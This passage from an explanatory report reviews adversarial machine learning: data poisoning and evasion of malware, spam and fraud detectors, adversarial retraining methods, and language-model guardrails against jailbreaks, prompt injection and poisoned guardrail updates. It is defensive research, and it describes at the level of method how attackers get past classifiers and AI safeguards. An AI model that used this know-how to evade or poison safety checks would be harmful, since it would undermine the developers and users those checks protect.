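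The sites did not carry out these attacks. Customers use the same records to find workers, so filling those records with false entries would have hurt the sites' business.

### Correct labels and a hidden pattern

According to *Trident* (2026), the main answer to drift in malware detection is to have experts label new samples regularly and then retrain the classifier. Developers often have experts label the samples that look least like the training data. Herzog and colleagues' attacker kept its samples from being selected by such a system, but an attacker may also want its samples to be selected.

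*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) describes an attacker who has 10% of the original training data. The attacker adds the same pattern to many harmless programs and makes them available to be collected for retraining. Experts correctly label the programs harmless, and the retrained classifier may learn to treat the pattern as a sign that a program is safe. The attacker then adds the pattern to malware.

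The table shows how often malware with the pattern fooled the classifier. The ranges cover three ways of designing the pattern.

| Pattern | Before poisoning | After poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Windows, small | 78–79% | 74–86% |
| Windows, large | 96–100% | 91–100% |
| Android, small | 71–72% | 87–88% |
| Android, large | 95–99% | almost 100% |

The same patterns already fooled the untouched classifier most of the time, so the high figures on the right are mostly not due to poisoning. Poisoning clearly helped with the small Android pattern, adding about 15 points, but on Windows it sometimes made the attack less successful. The attacker supplied every sample added during retraining, whereas a real company would collect many from other sources.

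To succeed completely, the malware must also avoid the drift detector, which sends the most unusual samples to analysts. More poisoning could make this harder. Some drift detectors compress each program into a few numbers and learn to reconstruct it from them. To tell many similar poisoned programs apart, such a detector may spread their numbers out, away from those of ordinary harmless software. Malware with the same pattern then looks unusual too, and an analyst examines it. A developer who tested only the classifier would miss this protection.

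### When nobody notices

Attackers can poison training data without planning to. An attack that nobody notices has no correct label for retraining, and many systems treat unflagged items as legitimate. Gmail's engineers faced this problem with unreported spam.

The same can happen with malware. *Trident* cites research showing that malware developers often submit early versions to public scanning services and keep changing them until no scanner flags them. Kamol and colleagues' labels would mark the finished program as benign, so a detector trained on them would learn to classify the most successful malware as harmless.

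Silent failure also distorts the figures that a developer would use to notice it. Suppose fraudsters make 1,000 payments using a new trick and the detector stops 100 of them. The bank learns about the other 900 only if customers complain:

| Missed payments reported | Labelled fraud | Labelled legitimate | Apparent detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 700 | 300 | 14% |
| 90 | 190 | 810 | 53% |
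| 0 | 100 | 900 | 100% |

The true detection rate is 10% in every row. With 600 complaints, the detector looks terrible, but retraining can fix it because most examples of the trick have the right label. With no complaints, the detector looks perfect, but its retraining data labels nine out of ten such payments as legitimate.

### Judging a classifier by its recovery

A classifier that is hard to evade can still be a bad choice if its developer can't tell when it fails. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues, 2018) proposes judging classifiers by how hard they are to evade and how easily developers can detect an attack and recover from it.

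They argue that these goals can conflict. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no features, and legitimate inputs have all of them while malicious inputs have none. A strict classifier that requires all ten passes only one random input in 1,024, but any attack that passes matches legitimate data on every feature, so retraining can't help. A lenient classifier that checks one feature passes half of all random inputs, but only one in 512 of those matches legitimate data completely, so the developer can usually recover by using the other nine features.

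Sethi and colleagues tested this with simulated attackers who could submit inputs and see the verdicts. One dataset was artificial, and another recorded mouse movements to distinguish people from bots:

| Data | Classifier | Attacks that pass | Attacks resembling legitimate data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, ten features | Strict | 4% | 67% |
| Artificial, ten features | Lenient | 99% | 10% |
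| Mouse movements | Strict | 88% | 23% |
| Mouse movements | Lenient | 99% | 1% |

Sethi and colleagues take the last column as evidence against strict classifiers, but the number of attacks that get through also matters. The column's percentages make most sense as shares of the attacks that passed. On that reading, out of 1,000 attacks on the artificial data, about 27 would both pass the strict classifier and resemble legitimate inputs, compared with 99 for the lenient one. The strict classifier also lets fewer attacks through overall. With mouse movements, the figures are about 202 for the strict classifier and 10 for the lenient one, which supports their argument. Whether strictness makes recovery harder therefore depends on the data and on how many attacks it stops.

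Their own design trains the deployed classifier on half the features and keeps the rest in reserve. Attackers can't learn from its verdicts that the reserved features matter. On a collection of phishing websites, this lowered accuracy from 93.1% to 89.4%, and 99% of attacks still passed. But a second classifier using the reserved features let only 47% of the same attacks through. When the two disagree, the developer gets a warning that doesn't depend on complaints and still has some useful features for retraining.

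The argument for measuring recovery is stronger than the evidence that the reserve achieves it. The reserve loses much of its value once the developer deploys it, because attackers can then test against it as well. Sethi and colleagues also shuffled their data and did not run repeated rounds of attack, detection and retraining. They counted any input that passed as a successful attack, while a real phisher needs a page that still steals passwords.

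### Protecting the update

One defence is to test how new data would affect a classifier before adding them to its training set. Nelson and colleagues trained small spam filters with and without each new message, then compared how the filters classified 50 messages with known labels. Each dictionary message made the filter misclassify at least 6.8 more legitimate messages on average, while ordinary spam never caused more than 4.4 additional errors. A cut-off between these two values caught every dictionary message and none of the 120 ordinary ones.

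This test failed against the attack on a single expected message, because the harm appeared only when that message arrived. Huang and colleagues also report an experiment in which removing the messages the test rejected lowered the share of legitimate mail that the filter classified correctly from 98% to 95%, though it raised the share for spam from 80% to 87%.

Developers can also limit how much any one source affects the result. For the network detector, Huang and colleagues used a method based on medians, which a few extreme values can't move far. A spam filter could limit how many word scores one message can change. But such limits work poorly when the poisoned data looks ordinary. Paladini and colleagues found that removing unusual training data brought no significant improvement, because the attackers imitated the customers' own behaviour in their fraudulent transfers.

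Independent labels help detect poisoned training data that looks ordinary. Wang and colleagues suggest collecting records from several sites, or posing as a customer to hire workers and noting which accounts do the job. A bank can ask customers to confirm a random sample of the payments its detector passed. If 1% of those payments are fraudulent, checking 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 0.01% are, the same chance requires about 30,000 checks, so random audits are much better at finding large campaigns than small ones.

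If a poisoned update gets through, the developer needs a clean model to replace it. Sethi and colleagues recommend keeping backup models that can take over during an attack. Copies of the training data from different dates are also useful, because retraining on the poisoned data would repeat the error. Rollback works best when the damage began suddenly. After months of gradual poisoning, the developer may not know which version was the last clean one, and that version may be too old to handle current traffic.

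All these defences depend on assumptions about the attacker. Testing new data works only if poison visibly worsens the detector's results on known examples, limits on influence work only if the poison is concentrated or unusual, and audits work only if a person can recognise it. A developer who retrains on observed attacks therefore still needs an adversary model for the data pipeline, which should cover who can add examples, who can influence their labels, and how far someone could shift the detector before anyone checks.

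Paladini and colleagues built such a model into their defence. They changed legitimate payments in ways a fraudster could, found the ones that fooled the detector, and added them to its training data as fraud. Against fraudsters with limited knowledge, this stopped some attacks completely and otherwise cut average losses by 32% to 96%. One type of detector improved less, however, and sometimes got worse. The method also increased false positives by 13% to 83%, so the bank would have to weigh the money saved against interrupting more legitimate payments.

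## Retraining on simulated attacks

Paladini and colleagues' defence for banks and Amazon's co-trained generator of fake registrations are both forms of retraining on simulated attacks. Developers also run attack simulations against language models. Everything a simulation produces is an attack, so its output needs no separate labelling, and the labelled examples are available before any real attacker has acted.

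### The worst permitted change

Ordinary training looks for the model with the lowest total loss on the training data. Adversarial training looks for the model with the lowest loss after an attacker has altered each malicious example in the most damaging way allowed:

minimise over θ: Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, legitimate) + Σ max ℓ(θ; x′, malicious), with x′ in Δ(xᵢ)

The first sum covers the legitimate training examples and the second covers the malicious ones. Δ(xᵢ) is the set of altered versions of xᵢ that the attacker can produce, and ℓ is the loss of model θ on one example. Δ contains everything the developer assumes about the attacker. If it is too small, it will omit real attacks, and if it is too large, training lowers the model's ordinary accuracy to stop attacks that nobody can carry out.

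With neural networks, developers usually approximate the maximum. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Bravo and colleagues, 2023) describes two common ways to do this. One takes a single step in the direction that raises the loss fastest. The other, projected gradient descent, takes several smaller steps and moves the result back into the permitted set after each one.

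The maximum assumes that attackers do whatever harms the classifier most, which Brückner and colleagues considered too pessimistic for spam. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, allow for attackers with other aims. They write O(θ, x) for the message a spammer sends in place of x when facing filter θ, and minimise

adversarial loss = Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, legitimate) + Σ ℓ(θ; O(θ, xᵢ), malicious) + penalty on large weights

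This is hard to minimise directly, because every change to the filter also changes the messages that spammers send.

### Adding attacks until none are new

*A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* avoids the difficulty with a procedure called RAD, which needs only an ordinary learner and a program that plays the attacker:

1. Fit the classifier to the training data.
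2. For each malicious training example, find the attacker's best altered version against that classifier.
3. Add the altered versions that are not yet in the training data, labelled as malicious.
4. Refit and repeat, stopping when step 2 produces nothing new.

A filter with a three-word vocabulary is enough to show a complete run. It is trained on one spam message, "pills", and two legitimate messages, "meeting" and "thanks". The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total is above zero.

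The learner starts with all weights at zero and goes through the messages repeatedly. If a spam message scores below 1, the learner adds 1 to the weight of each word in it. If a legitimate message scores above −1, the learner subtracts 1 from the weight of each of its words. The simulated spammer adds as few words as possible and cannot remove "pills".

| Round | Weight of "pills" | Weight of "meeting" | Weight of "thanks" | Spammer's best disguise |
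|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | Add "meeting" (score 0, delivered) |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 | Add both words (score 0, delivered) |
| 3 | 3 | −1 | −1 | None (adding both gives 1, blocked) |

After the first attack, the refitted filter also blocks "pills" with "thanks", a disguise that was not in its training data. After the second attack, the spammer has no way past the refitted filter, so the procedure stops.

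The extra weight on "pills" also affects legitimate mail. A pharmacist's message containing "pills" and "meeting" scores 0 in the first round and reaches its recipient, but scores 2 in the third, so the filter blocks it. If that message had been in the training data, no set of weights could have classified every message correctly, because the pharmacist's message has the same features as the first disguised spam.

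### Why the procedure works when it stops

When RAD stops, the training data already contain the attacker's best reply to the final classifier for every malicious example. The training loss therefore includes every term of the adversarial loss. It also includes the original malicious examples and the attacks from earlier rounds, and none of these extra terms can be negative. This gives

lowest possible adversarial loss ≤ final classifier's adversarial loss ≤ final classifier's training loss

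Refitting lowers the quantity on the right, which is an upper bound on the other two. So a low final training loss guarantees that the simulated attacker can do little damage to the training examples. In the three-word example, every message meets the learner's target, so no permitted disguise of the training spam can succeed.

The bound can be loose because the training loss counts every disguise. If the training data contains ten disguises of each spam message, the loss counts all ten, even though a spammer would now use only one. The extra copies also raise the share of spam in the training data, which pushes the filter towards blocking more messages. A developer might want to remove or down-weight old attacks to restore the balance, but Li and Vorobeychik note that the guarantee would then no longer hold.

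The guarantee also depends on the simulated attacker finding the best disguise, which is computationally hard for many models of the attacker. If the simulated attacker misses it, a real spammer might find a better disguise than the simulation did. The RAD experiments used a simple search that picks a feature at random, changes it if that helps the attacker, and continues until changes stop helping. Restarting the search from several random points quickly reduced how often it missed the best disguise. Even with a perfect search, the inequality covers only the training messages and the kinds of change the developer allowed for.

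### Comparison with the exact solution

Li and Vorobeychik also used an integer program called SMA to solve the original problem exactly for linear filters with yes-or-no features. Like RAD, SMA builds a list of attacks round by round. For each candidate filter, it computes which listed attack each spammer would choose and counts only the loss from that attack. RAD counts the loss from every attack it has added, which is cruder but works with an ordinary learning algorithm.

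*A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* compares its retraining method, RAD, with SMA on Enron email with 30 features. RAD's F1 was nearly as high as SMA's, and it ran much faster. An ordinary SVM was far more fragile under the same attacks. The comparison covers only small problems because SMA can handle only dozens of features, even after the spammers are grouped into 100 clusters. RAD can handle thousands, but nobody knows how close it comes to the best possible filter with the 2,000 features used in its larger tests.

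In those tests, RAD made logistic regression, an SVM and a neural network much more robust. It usually stopped after 5 to 20 rounds. On unaltered data, the retrained classifiers were never significantly worse than the ordinary ones and were sometimes better, perhaps because the extra spam helped them generalise.

The simulated spammer in most of these tests chose the message x′ that minimised

f(x′) + c(x′, x)

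where f is the filter's score and c is the cost of turning x into x′. If the result still did not get through, the spammer sent the original. This spammer keeps lowering the score for as long as doing so is worth the cost, even once the message would already pass. RAD therefore trains on messages with more harmless words than they need, which Dalvi and colleagues' filter did not expect.

RAD still worked well when the filter's developer assumed that the spammer's costs rose exponentially but they actually rose with the square of the changes. This is a mild error, since the assumed spammer and the actual one change the same words for much the same reasons.

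For a harder test, the researchers used data from an earlier experiment in which volunteers had altered ten spam and phishing emails to get them past an SVM filter. They fitted a model to the volunteers' behaviour, used it as RAD's simulated attacker, and tested the retrained filter on the volunteers' real submissions. It caught clearly more of them than the ordinary filter did. The volunteers were also much weaker attackers than the automated search, which suggests simulated attacks can greatly overstate the danger. But the sample of emails was small, and the volunteers never had a chance to adapt to the retrained filter.

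Li and Vorobeychik call repeated retraining on new data a weak solution because attackers adapt quickly and labelling is expensive. The 2016 experiments do not test this claim, because their ordinary classifiers were trained only once, on unaltered data.

### Attacks that leave the file working

Researchers developed much of adversarial training on images. Any change to an image's pixels still produces an image, but modified malware has to keep working. Even so, when *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) tested four defences on neural networks, adversarial training was the only one that did not perform worse on malware than on images.

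Most simulated attackers change a list of feature values and never build a file. Some of those lists may not match any possible file. For example, adding a harmless object to a PDF makes the file larger, so a list that adds an object but reduces the file size may be impossible. Other lists describe files that could exist but would do no harm, because the attacker has deleted the part that carries out the attack. Training a detector on these lists, labelled as malware, teaches it to flag harmless files.

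In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) measured how much this matters for PDF malware. They called an attack realizable if it produces a working malicious file. Their main example was EvadeML, a program that randomly deletes, inserts and swaps objects in a malicious PDF. It runs each variant in a sandbox, an isolated computer, to check that the file still behaves maliciously. It keeps the variants that the detector scores as least malicious and alters them again, for up to 20 generations.

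They retrained a detector called SL2013, which records whether each of 6,087 structural paths is present in a PDF. A structural path is the route from the top of the file's tree of objects to one particular object. In one version of RAD, EvadeML supplied working files made from 40 malicious PDFs. In another, the simulated attacker changed feature values directly. Tong and colleagues then ran EvadeML against each detector, starting from 100 other malicious PDFs:

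| Simulated attacks used in training | EvadeML attacks that failed |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Changes to feature values | 60% |
| Working evasive files | 96% |
| Changes to feature values, with conserved features fixed | 87% |

Training on working files was clearly better than training on arbitrary feature changes, and it barely affected accuracy on ordinary files. But ten rounds took about six days on two servers, mostly because the sandbox had to run so many variants. Changing feature values needs no sandbox, but the most aggressive version, which gave the 60%, needed so many more rounds that it took nearly as long. That version also lowered detection slightly when the developer allowed very few false positives, as developers of real detectors must.

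The method in the last row keeps the simulation realistic with less computation. Some features are conserved: an attacker cannot change one on its own without breaking the malware. For example, many malicious PDFs use JavaScript, so the file's structure must include the object that holds the script.

Tong and colleagues used a program to find these features. For each malicious PDF, it deleted one object at a time and ran the rest of the file in the sandbox. If the malicious behaviour continued, the object was unnecessary. The program then replaced each of the remaining objects with one from a harmless file and tested again. A feature was conserved if both deletion and replacement stopped the attack. The program combined the results from the 40 PDFs and discarded features that were unnecessary in most of them.

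Only eight of SL2013's 6,087 features were conserved. When ordinary feature selection was set to keep eight features, only three of those it kept were conserved ones. It selects features that separate today's malware from harmless files, and many of these work only because attackers have not bothered to change them. For instance, malicious PDFs often have little ordinary content, but an attacker can easily add some.

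A detector that used only the eight features resisted every EvadeML attack, but at a setting that wrongly flagged 4% of harmless PDFs, it still missed 11% of unaltered malware. The features were more useful as a limit on the simulated attacker, which could change everything except them. Herzog and colleagues' constrained Android detector relies on similar knowledge about what attackers can change.

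The choice of conserved features can matter a lot. On SL2013, holding only the four JavaScript features fixed stopped all of EvadeML's attacks. On Hidost, a newer version of the same detector, holding only the JavaScript features fixed stopped 53%, while holding all seven conserved features fixed stopped 100%. Without retraining on simulated attacks, Hidost stopped 2%.

Realism mattered less for PDFRate, a detector that uses a file's content and metadata instead of its structure. Training on unrestricted feature changes already protected it against EvadeML. In the version with yes-or-no features, holding the conserved features fixed mainly reduced the loss of accuracy on ordinary files. Whether a simple simulation is good enough therefore depends on what the detector measures as well as on the attack.

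### Attacks that were not in the training data

Training on working files looked best against EvadeML, but the ranking changed when Tong and colleagues tried five other attacks.

MalGAN uses a neural network to choose harmless features to add to malware. In most cases, the detectors trained on EvadeML's files caught none of MalGAN's attacks, while the detectors trained on feature changes that left conserved features fixed caught all of them. Reverse Mimicry, which hides a malicious payload inside a harmless PDF, also defeated the EvadeML-trained detectors in most cases.

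This is probably because EvadeML supplied only a narrow sample of possible attacks. Ten rounds with 40 starting files produce at most 400 examples, all from one search method. The simulated attacker that changes feature values can try combinations EvadeML would never reach, and holding the conserved features constant rules out many useless combinations.

This result is also relevant to ordinary retraining, because a detector trained on EvadeML's files is in much the same position as one thoroughly retrained on a single observed attack. Both detectors are well prepared for the attack they were trained on but may have no protection against the next. The developer could add examples of MalGAN's attacks after they appeared, but Tong and colleagues did not test how quickly that would repair the detector, or how well a detector trained on both attacks would handle a third.

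Another attack exploited a bug in the program that extracts PDFRate's features. A detector that relied only on conserved features failed completely, because the attack disguised them. A detector trained on simulated changes that left those features fixed still caught 98% of the attacks. The simulation was based on the mistaken assumption that attackers could never change these features, but the detector had also learned to use others. An adversary model can therefore be wrong in one respect and still produce a useful classifier.

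### Card fraud

Simulated payments, like simulated files, can be impossible to produce in practice. A fraudster chooses the amount, time and card for a payment, but the detector also uses features that combine many payments, such as how often the card was used in the past 24 hours. A simulated fraudster cannot simply raise that count from 5 to 12, because someone would have to make seven more payments at the right times.

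Melo and colleagues, at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, therefore let their simulated fraudster alter only the payment itself, then updated the other features to match. If a card's payments over the past hour total 1,200 and the fraudster cuts the current one from 100 to 50, the total becomes 1,150. Changing a payment's time affects many totals at once. Recalculating them exactly would be slow, so the team trained separate models to estimate these effects and dropped features that they could not estimate well.

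With help from fraud experts, they gave each change a cost:

| Change | Cost |
|---|---|
| Network details, such as the internet address | 3 |
| Location | 4 |
| Time of payment | Up to 18 |
| Amount | Up to 26 |
| New card number, other card details unchanged | 33 |
| Completely different card | 49 |

The simulated fraudster had a fixed budget and repeatedly made whichever change lowered the fraud score most. In each round, the program disguised 5% of the fraudulent payments in the training data and updated the detector, a LightGBM model. The data included about 34 million online card payments. The first ten weeks were for training, the next four for choosing settings and the last six for testing. Because the test payments came after the training payments, the results include some ordinary drift.

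The detectors were scored on the area under the part of the detection curve with at most 1% false positives, because a bank can investigate only a limited number of alarms. Moderate attacks cut the ordinary detector's performance by about 30%, and adversarial training prevented these drops. Very aggressive attacks reduced the ordinary detector to random guessing. Without an attack, the adversarially trained detectors performed 4% to 7% worse than the ordinary one, and those trained on the strongest attacks lost the most.

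These figures allow a rough estimate of when adversarial training is worthwhile. If it recovers the full 30% during attacks, the gain outweighs a 7% loss in quiet periods when such attacks are present more than about 19% of the time. With a 4% loss, the threshold is about 12%. The calculation assumes, as the test did, that every fraudster adapts during an attack. If only some adapt, the benefit is smaller.

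A detector trained against fraudsters with a budget of 30, too little to change cards, did better against weak attacks than detectors trained with larger budgets. A bank that knows its fraudsters rarely have spare cards would therefore lose accuracy by training its detector against fraudsters who do.

The fraudsters in the test followed the same rules and costs as those in training. Melo and colleagues say they would like to use data from a period when real fraudsters had changed their behaviour, as Tan and colleagues could with the attacks of January 2023. They also present adversarial training as a way to avoid frequent, expensive retraining, but do not compare it with an ordinary detector trained on newer labels.

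### When the features run out

Maiorca, Biggio and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Detection of Flash Malware*, divided the harm from an attack into a part that retraining can remove and a part that it can't. Let E be a classifier's error rate on unaltered files and Eₐ its error rate on attacked ones. If f* is the best classifier for unaltered files and f′ the best one for attacked files, then

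Eₐ(f*) − E(f*) = [Eₐ(f′) − E(f*)] + [Eₐ(f*) − Eₐ(f′)]

The first bracket is the feature vulnerability, the extra error that remains even after perfect retraining. The second is the learning vulnerability, the extra error that retraining can remove. Suppose an attack raises the error rate from 2% to 40%, and the best possible retraining brings it down to 25%. Of the 38-point increase, 23 points come from the features and 15 from the learner, so training on more simulated attacks can remove at most 15 points.

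Maiorca and colleagues tested this on Flash files, a format that websites once used for animations and games. Their detector counted the types of content in each file and the system functions that its code used, keeping the 50 features that best separated malicious from benign files. The attacker could add content but not remove any, so that the malware would keep working. With about 100 additions, the malicious files evaded every SVM completely. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, still caught about 40% of them, but the attacker had designed those files to fool an SVM.

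The researchers then altered 1,000 malicious training files in three ways, added the resulting 3,000 examples to the training data and retrained the detectors. This gave little protection against new attacks. Maiorca and colleagues concluded that no feature was both much more common in malware than in benign files and impossible to disguise. An attacker could make malicious files look the same as benign ones by adding enough ordinary content.

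They supported this by estimating how much the modified malware overlapped with benign files. The overlap sets an upper limit on the error that even the best classifier would make. With 100 additions, the attack raised this limit by 7.6 percentage points against the original SVM and by 13.1 against the retrained one. Retraining had made the easier disguises ineffective, so the attacker made the malware more similar to benign files.

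The evidence suggests a feature problem but is incomplete. The estimate assumes that both groups of files follow bell-shaped distributions with the same spread, and it is only an upper limit on the unavoidable error, so it can rise more than the error does. The researchers also added simulated attacks only once, whereas RAD continues until it finds no new ones. Adding the first batch barely affected ordinary accuracy, which Maiorca and colleagues took as a sign that those attacks still differed considerably from benign files. More rounds might therefore have helped, at least until the attacks became indistinguishable from benign files. After that, somebody would have to add a feature, as with image spam.

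### Simulated attacks and later malware

Simulated attacks start from malware that the developer already has, which may look quite different from next year's. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) studies attacks and changes in malware over time together. Its older malware dates from March to May 2024, and its newer malware includes many new families. It compares training on simulated attacks made from the older malware with training on those made from the newer malware. One kind of attack follows the gradient for 5 steps in training and 20 in testing, so the test attack is stronger than the one used in training. Another, MalGuise, alters the program itself.

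Maiorca and colleagues had already tested hardened detectors on later malware from real attackers. They trained on malicious Flash files that first appeared before 2016 and tested on 787 from 2016:

| Detector | Malware caught, ordinary training | Malware caught, with simulated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear SVM | 69.5% | 85.1% |
| Random forest | 65.7% | 75.0% |
| Linear SVM | 77.9% | Not tested |

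Training on simulated attacks had done little against a determined attacker, but it helped considerably against real new malware. Maiorca and colleagues say this is because most new malware is a variant of something older, and the simulated changes resembled the small differences between variants. Simulated attacks can therefore be useful even if no attacker ever studies the detector.

The test files were all malicious, however, so the percentages do not show how many benign files each detector would wrongly flag. A detector that flagged more files of any kind would also score higher, although hardening had hardly changed the balance between detection and false alarms in the earlier test on mixed files. The ordinary detectors also received no malware from 2016, so some of the SVM's gain of nearly 16 points might have disappeared after a first update.

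## Safeguards for language models

Developers of language models use both simulated attacks and retraining to defend against two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model gives help it would normally refuse, such as advice on making a chemical weapon. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other document, hoping the model will follow them when somebody else asks it to read the document. Developers train the model itself to resist both attacks, and they add separate classifiers, often called guardrails, that check its inputs and outputs.

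A jailbreaker has more freedom than the simulated attackers in the malware experiments, who could change only the items on a list. A request in free text can be worded in almost any way, so no developer can list every change an attacker might make. But a jailbreak has to produce a useful answer, so the defender can have a classifier check the answer as well as the request.

Jailbreakers can also try many times. Stopping 95% of spam keeps an inbox usable, but if 5% of jailbreak attempts succeed independently, a persistent user has a better than even chance of success within 14 attempts and a 95% chance within 59. Real attempts are not independent, since a safeguard that stops one wording will often stop similar ones. The developer can also notice dozens of blocked requests from one account and act on them.

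The harm from one successful attack varies far more with language models than with spam filters. Getting a chatbot to swear does little damage, but getting detailed help with a biological weapon could contribute to many deaths.

### Multiplying a few observed attacks

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, observed that outsiders had publicly broken many jailbreak defences within hours of their release. Instead of trying to build one that would hold, they studied how quickly a developer could repair one. Their procedure updates a guardrail that checks each request before the language model answers it:

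1. The developer finds one or more jailbreaks that have already succeeded.
2. A language model summarises how each one works and writes variants that ask for other harmful things, up to 1,000 for each type of jailbreak.
3. The developer fine-tunes the guardrail, meaning trains it further, on the variants and on ordinary harmless requests.
4. The developer sets the threshold so that the guardrail's refusal rate stays the same.

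Peng and colleagues tested this on six types of jailbreak and three language models. With a single example of each type, the update cut the success rate of new jailbreaks of the same types by 99.6% on average, and that of modified versions by 93.6%. Across both groups, about 12% of attacks succeeded when the guardrail trained only on repeated copies of the observed examples, compared with about 1.3% when it trained on the full set of variants.

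The method uses retraining on both observed and simulated attacks. Its adversary model assumes only that other people will use much the same trick for other purposes.

The test conditions were favourable. Peng and colleagues assumed that the developer could recognise successful jailbreaks afterwards, and they prepared the modified versions in advance, so no attacker adapted to the updated guardrail. For the approach to work, they wrote, the developer has to find and block new jailbreaks before malicious users exploit them, and each failure has to do little harm.

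### Retraining as jailbreaks change

A guardrail can go out of date within months. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Weekly retraining cut the share it missed from 4% to 0.3%, at a setting that wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless requests. The retraining used the detector's own verdicts as labels, so it needed no human labels after the first month.

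An Android detector that labelled its own training data had quickly become corrupted. Piet and colleagues attribute their better result to jailbreaks changing slowly, so that most new ones resembled old ones closely enough for the detector to label them correctly. Some of their data came from a website where users shared jailbreaks, which the researchers sampled in proportion to users' votes. Popular jailbreaks therefore appeared repeatedly in the data, which favours retraining. The study also assumes that attackers don't adapt to the detector, so it measures drift more than how attackers respond.

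To catch completely new jailbreaks, Piet and colleagues built a second detector that needs no training. It checks whether a suspicious prompt also gets a language model to answer other questions known to be harmful. When set to wrongly flag 1% of harmless requests, it missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% for the retrained detector. However, it caught some that the retrained detector missed, and they suggest using it to alert analysts.

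*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) instead updates the guardrail when it detects requests unlike those in its training data. It needed a median of two update steps to reach its best defence against a new wave of attacks. A later test found that the guardrail did not update when harmful requests looked like ordinary traffic, because the detector never flagged them.

That test comes from *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which describes a guardrail that the Chinese company Sangfor runs for its customers. Since April 2026, Sangfor has updated it mainly through a largely automatic process. Staff confirm that something harmful is getting through and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. For a new subject such as gambling, the harmless examples cover the same subject with a different purpose, such as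 discouraging people from gambling, so that the guardrail doesn't learn to block every mention of it.

The current guardrail classifies each example eight times. The program keeps every example that the guardrail misclassifies or is uncertain about, and some of the rest. It then trains a new guardrail from the original base model on everything kept so far. This keeps old attacks in the training data and makes a bad update easy to discard. A new version goes into service only if its F1 is at least 95 on the new threat and has fallen by no more than 5 points on any earlier one.

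An update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the old manual process. Over two months the system handled 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language that the example-writing models handled poorly. F1 on gambling rose from 52 to 99. The final version scored between 92 and 97 on three sets of jailbreaks that the researchers rebuilt from published work and never used for training.

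These are good results for retraining, with some qualifications. The 16 to 24 hours begin when staff start confirming a threat, so they exclude any time it went unnoticed. Three of the six threats that Ming and colleagues examine in detail were new subjects to block rather than new ways of disguising a request. In those cases the guardrail had to follow a change in what counted as harmful, which could have happened without an attacker. The test set for each threat also stayed the same after the update, so the scores don't show whether users found another way past the guardrail.

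Sangfor keeps the human confirmation step because it makes the process harder to poison. *Rapid Poison* found that, with a poisoning rate of 1%, attackers who altered only jailbreak examples could make a guardrail updated by the Rapid Response method misclassify nearly all the inputs they targeted.

A developer can also learn from attacks on other people's systems. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) regularly searches for new jailbreak datasets and research papers, and adds examples and summaries to the knowledge bases it uses. This can prepare the system for an attack its own users haven't tried yet, but only if somebody has published the attack.

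### Training from written rules

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, took a more anticipatory approach. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a set of written rules about permitted and restricted content. For chemical weapons, the rules permit explaining high-school chemistry but restrict help with acquiring certain chemicals.

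A language model without safety training writes requests and answers that cover all these categories. Other programs translate and paraphrase them, or combine them with known jailbreak styles. Anthropic then trains one classifier on requests and another on answers. The second updates its score as the answer appears and can stop the model partway through.

In the adversary model, the rules describe what attackers want, and the alterations are a guess at how they will ask for it. The rules should stay accurate for longer, because somebody who wants to make a chemical weapon can reword a question in response to a new classifier but still needs the same chemistry. In this respect the restricted content resembles the conserved features of malicious PDF files, although language offers many more ways to disguise it.

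Sharma and colleagues offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly all harmful questions in a domain. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. None of the jailbreaks they reported got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gave. One seemed to, because a programming error let the model continue briefly after the classifier had flagged its answer.

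However, this prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would be unacceptable in a product. A later version for chemical weapons raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. In an automated test, it blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model's safety training alone. But the thousands of hours of human testing were done on the prototype, and the later version had faced only automated attacks.

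### Better protection for less computing

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found attacks that could get past classifiers that judged requests and answers separately. They switched to a single classifier that reads the answer together with the request. The new classifier worked without special training because it had information the old ones lacked. A larger model also took over checking answers, so the extra context may not explain the whole improvement.

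Reading everything with a large classifier is expensive, so they added a cheaper check in front of it. The final version uses a probe, a simple linear classifier that reads the numbers the protected model computes as it writes. The probe costs almost nothing to run and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. For that traffic, the final score is

0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × larger classifier's score

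An oversensitive probe is acceptable because a false alarm only leads to a closer check. Combining the two scores also helps because their errors tend to differ.

In the table, a jailbreak is serious if it got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Computing cost (original = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Test queries | Real traffic refused |
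|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request and answer judged separately | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reads both | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and larger classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

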